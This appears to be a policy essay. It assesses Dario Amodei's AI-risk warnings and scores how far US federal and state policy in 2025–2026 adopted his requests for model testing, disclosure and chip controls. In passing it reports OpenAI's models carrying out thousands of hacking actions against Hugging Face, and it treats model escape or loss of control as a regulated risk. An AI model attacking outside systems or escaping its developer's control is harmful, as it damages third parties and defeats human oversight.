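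They could also leave the subject to others. Jackman's association spent much of its time publicizing the government's safety statistics, because an endorsement from a third party was more credible. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the federal government licensed pilots, certified aircraft and published the causes of accidents. The industry had asked for this law because its leaders thought flying would not grow without it. AI has no such system in the United States. Amodei is among those asking for one, and if he got it, he would have less reason to talk about safety himself.

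Silence did not keep the public calm. In early 1989, after decades of this silence and a winter of accidents, 64% of Americans thought flying was less safe than it had been five years earlier, according to a poll quoted in The Holmes Report. But the magazine found no sign that they were flying less. In the 1930s, some crashes did reduce air travel. TIME reported that five accidents in the far West within two months temporarily halved United's traffic on the Pacific Coast.

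AI companies also differ from airlines in who bears the risk. A plane crash mostly kills people who chose to fly, while an engineered pandemic would kill people who had never used AI. Passengers can also look up decades of safety statistics before they buy a ticket, but no comparable record exists for pandemics caused by AI. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly while Amodei was giving his warnings, so he probably did not scare away many buyers. But the people Baker worried about are often not customers, and residents can vote against a data center whether or not they use Claude.

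### Warnings that cost an industry money

Amodei's statements to legislators and the press are public warnings rather than advertisements, and aviation has had its own argument about such warnings. On December 5, 1988, an anonymous caller told the American embassy in Helsinki that a woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt within two weeks. The embassy in Moscow passed the warning on to the roughly 2,000 Americans in the city. Other travelers heard nothing, and Flight 103, which began in Frankfurt, exploded 16 days after the call.

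Industry representatives argued that week that publicizing every threat would cause chaos and let anyone with a telephone shut down air travel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Making All Threats Public Would Play Into Terrorists’ Hands, Airline Experts Say* (1988). They had a point, since investigators concluded that the Helsinki call was unconnected to the bombing. But the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) found only one person who had changed travel plans because of the warning. It objected to warning only some people and recommended a way to decide case by case when to warn everyone. Later that year, Congress required guidelines for these decisions.

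The commission's approach suggests that Amodei's warnings are better judged by whether they are credible and people can act on them than by whether they hurt business. His call for testing models that might help someone make a biological weapon meets this standard fairly well. His forecast about entry-level office jobs is harder for an individual to act on, and if it turns out wrong, people may take his next warning less seriously.

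### Experiments on admitting risks

Researchers in other fields have tested what happens when a speaker admits a danger. In the most relevant study, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes descriptions of a new Covid-19 vaccine, some open about its drawbacks and others vague and reassuring. Openness made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered that trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

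If the same is true of AI, candor improves credibility, as Amodei argues, but also makes people less willing to accept the product, as Baker argues. However, people may judge a chief executive more harshly than they judge health authorities, which do not sell vaccines.

Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust only slightly. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, that presented facts with or without a statement of their uncertainty. People trusted the numbers and their source slightly less when told of the uncertainty, mostly when it was described in words rather than given as a numerical range.

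Hospitals risk more when they admit mistakes. After the University of Michigan's health system started telling patients about its errors and offering compensation, new malpractice claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study that reported this drop had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere too. The health system also offered money and an explanation along with the bad news, which AI companies mostly have not done.

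What a speaker says after an admission also matters. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion research compared one-sided messages with messages that also mentioned the other side. Messages that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of about 0.08, roughly the difference between persuading 54% of people and 46%. Messages that left the objection unanswered were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, except in advertising, where they did no worse. This suggests that a film full of hard questions should answer some of them.

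### Showing the pilot

Anthropic could advertise safety indirectly, as American Airlines did. In 1989, the airline's spokesman said of safety that "you do it; you don't talk about it," but its advertisements praised the skill and training of its pilots and mechanics. Fly the Branded Skies argues that any commercial with a pilot in it is really about safety. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a film about the people who test its models, or about an outside laboratory checking Claude's protein designs. Baker would probably like such a film, and the airline history supports him insofar as Anthropic has little to gain from frightening people in an advertisement.

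The airline comparison does not support asking Amodei to say less about danger in public debate. Airlines could advertise hostesses and ham sandwiches rather than safety because inspectors were checking the planes and would tell the public why one had crashed. Until somebody does that job for AI, a company that kept quiet about danger would lack the inspections and public explanations that made the airlines' silence acceptable.

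## Whether Amodei had lost the argument over regulation

Amodei denied Baker's claim that he had lost the argument over regulation. He contrasted the testing that the Trump administration was reportedly planning with the situation six months earlier, when most of the industry still wanted to override all state AI regulation and there was no apparent federal approach.

Amodei was right that policy had moved toward his position since the winter. But even by December, the federal government had adopted almost none of his requests in the form he had made them, so Baker was closer to the truth about results.

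### What Amodei had asked for

Amodei made most of his requests in his June essay. He wanted mandatory outside tests for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and a government power to block dangerous models. He also wanted protections against political favoritism, security standards for model weights, prompt reports of safety incidents, and tighter controls on chips going to China.

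Amodei's other requests had less to do with dangerous models. To slow job losses, he suggested tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paying job. He wanted the government to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies. In July, he added in Anthropic's statement on open-weight models that mandatory tests should cover both open and closed models.

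He had also opposed overriding state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them.

### The states keep their laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times in June and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Republican leaders tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill that autumn, but gave up in December. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

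SB 53 requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

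Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). So it goes further than the law Amodei had cited to Baker.

### Voluntary testing and a forced withdrawal

Federal policy changed on June 2, when Trump signed an executive order that told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the government would help select. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in the order that rules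 out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order over concerns that it might make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He could not have made the reviews compulsory on his own authority. Just Security argues that mandatory licensing would have needed an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

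Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to shut both models off for everyone until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a "chaotic federal ban" and said it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

The legal basis was weak. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but Claude's users receive the model's answers, not the model itself. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, those answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a release. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled items, but Trump's officials rescinded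 it in May 2025.

Officials may also have had motives other than safety. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over limits on the military's use of Claude, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* included the suspicion that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. But on June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that Anthropic was not being singled out. That seems right about the policy as a whole, though OpenAI got a request before release, while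 Anthropic got an order after customers had started using its models.

This was hardly the path Amodei preferred, because officials had used the power to block models but without the protections he wanted. It also gave some support to Baker, who had warned against a few companies and politicians controlling AI, since politicians were now choosing who could use GPT-5.6.

### Would open-weight models be tested?

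The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and showed it to AI companies on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that posed national security risks. It excluded open models and stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

In an August 15 post, Amodei nevertheless described the administration's reported approach as including tests of open-weight models "when they get closer to the frontier." He appears to have relied on newer reports. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, had reported on August 5 that officials called the exemption current policy but were considering a change. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) also reported that exempt models might face review later if they made a breakthrough in capabilities. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White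 House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

The two accounts describe different dates. The framework that companies saw on August 4 exempted open-weight models, and by August 13 officials reportedly planned to add the most capable ones. Benzinga's article on the dispute mentioned only the earlier report, so Amodei looked mistaken. But he did leave out that the reviews were voluntary, although he had asked for mandatory ones weeks earlier.

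Including open-weight models would also accomplish less than it seems to, because the most capable one that summer, Kimi K3, was Chinese, and a Chinese company had little reason to volunteer its model for an American security review. An American publisher might take part, but anyone who wanted to avoid the delay could legally refuse. The administration has not published the framework or any revision of it, so by December outsiders still could not confirm that the change had happened.

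### A rulebook that outsiders can't read

Leaked details suggest the framework would be a real burden for the leading companies. Axios reported that during the 30-day review, a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Many companies with weaker models would probably not be covered. This partly fits Amodei's idea of rules that slow the leaders and spare their challengers. But the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, so a company with a borderline model would have to ask officials whether it was covered.

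Nolan (2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy and that critics thought the government might be deciding who got a head start. Semafor reported that some firms might not volunteer because they did not know enough about the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the tests themselves. Mitchell quotes him as adding, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a public records request for the framework's text.

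The administration still had not published its framework for testing AI models on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, officials were refusing to release information about it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

This is a serious problem for Amodei's claim of progress. He had compared fair institutions to courts, but a company can't argue in court about a rule it has never seen. CAISI, the body he most wanted to do the testing, also became less open. Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told it to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration implemented the June order.

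Writers with different politics concluded that the government had created a licensing system without calling it one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only." Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration's system looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. The June events made this conclusion plausible, since a developer that declined a review could not be sure the Commerce Department would let it keep selling its model.

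### Anthropic's own bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have given the government less power over AI models than Amodei's June essay seemed to ask for.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

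These conditions could be hard to meet. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone trying to make one. The harm is foreseeable, but a judge might well decide that it is not imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

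Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours, but the companies they checked could pay them. In June, Amodei had wanted either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorized and inspected. Hashim writes that the draft set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

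Hashim compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but the FRONTIER Act has stricter requirements for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would also have kept state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim thought the draft handled company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act.

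Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. In June, officials had effectively taken its two best models off the market on a doubtful legal theory, and a court hearing would have made that much harder. Amodei's comparison of good institutions to courts suggests he would like this part of the draft. But the draft protected developers from the government so thoroughly that it might not have protected the public from a dangerous model. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that the government would be unable to enforce rules against everyone.

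Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft turned the company's June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people take a draft bill to be what its sponsor is asking for. Cimino acknowledged that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

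Amodei distanced himself further on December 7. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task. If so, the June essay is a better guide to what he personally wanted. But members of Congress had no way of knowing this in the autumn, and the draft gave them reason to think Anthropic might settle for less.

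### The scorecard

The table shows the status of Amodei's main requests on the day he answered Baker and in early December. "Rejected" includes requests on which the government took no significant action.

| Request | August 15, 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws for frontier developers | Partly adopted: laws in three states, one in force | Partly adopted: no federal law |
| No override of state laws without a federal standard | Adopted | Adopted so far |
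| Mandatory outside tests for four kinds of risk | Partly adopted: voluntary federal reviews, mainly of hacking | Partly adopted: no known change |
| Tests for open-weight models near the frontier | Rejected, but reportedly under revision | Unconfirmed |
| Power to block models, with protections against abuse | Partly adopted: the power without the protections | Partly adopted: no known change |
| Security standards and incident reports | Partly adopted: state law only | Partly adopted: state law only |
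| Tighter chip controls on China | Partly adopted | Partly adopted, with a stricter rule |
| Help for workers who lose jobs to AI | Rejected | Rejected |
| Limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Rejected | Rejected |

The only request Amodei got in full was for Congress not to take an action. Most of the others are marked "partly adopted", a label that covers a wide range of outcomes. For example, a voluntary review of hacking abilities falls far short of mandatory tests for biological weapons and loss of control, and a reader could reasonably mark that row "rejected".

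The administration's record on chips was mixed. In December 2025, it decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to China, a move Amodei strongly opposed. But since November 19, 2026, companies have needed licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

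Little changed between August and December. The FRONTIER Act, which could change several rows of the table, had not become law. Baker had in effect said that Amodei had lost "at least for now", which was mostly right about federal law but mostly wrong about the states.

### Why federal policy moved

Even the partial successes would not show that Amodei had persuaded anyone. Officials might have acted because of his advocacy, because AI systems had caused trouble, or because new models worried national security officials. The timing and content of their actions help to distinguish these explanations.

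The June order looks mostly like a response to security concerns. PYMNTS reports that Trump spent 2025 and early 2026 keeping the federal government out of AI, then abruptly changed course when Anthropic and OpenAI produced powerful new models. The law firm Lewis Brisbois also says these models' capabilities prompted the order. The order concentrated on hacking and did little about biological weapons, loss of control or jobs. If Amodei's arguments had persuaded the administration, we would expect the order to address more of the risks he listed.

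Amodei's June essay came too late to influence the order, which had already been issued when he welcomed it there. Anthropic had been making similar arguments for years, but the administration was already fighting the company and would probably not have listened to its chief executive's advice.

Anthropic did influence the policy in another way, by building Claude Mythos Preview and announcing in April that the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous for general release. Unlike Amodei's forecasts about jobs, this warning concerned an existing model that officials could test. The warning probably made the government face the issue sooner. The government would likely have faced it soon anyway, because it was worried enough about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to restrict that model in June.

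AI incidents explain less of the change than their publicity suggests. OpenAI's models carried out some 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to a Hugging Face analysis that Mitchell cites. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration completed its framework days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed breaches. But Trump had ordered the work in June, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The breaches may have made it harder to abandon or weaken the framework.

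They are an even less likely reason for the reported change on open-weight models, since the models involved were closed. Kimi K3 is a more likely reason, though this is a guess because no official has publicly explained the change. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that rapid advances by Chinese developers had reopened the debate about open models.

Amodei wrote in June that evidence of AI's risks, its economic effects and "a remarkable public backlash" had together made policymakers unusually open to action. If he was right about the backlash, it helped to produce some of the regulation he wanted, even as it blocked the data centers Baker wanted. Baker therefore can't easily argue both that Amodei's warnings strongly fueled the backlash and that they achieved nothing in Washington. And because Amodei thinks the backlash comes mainly from mistrust,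 he can't take much credit for the policies it brought about.

Amodei has a better claim to influence in the states, though Anthropic did not start any of the three laws. Its endorsement of SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed the bill, made it harder for opponents to argue that no leading developer could accept it. But the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had been working on such a law since SB 1047, and an expert group that Newsom appointed had recommended transparency rules in June. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that June too. At the time, Anthropic had not taken a position on the act, and its co-founder Jack Clark had criticized it as too broad.
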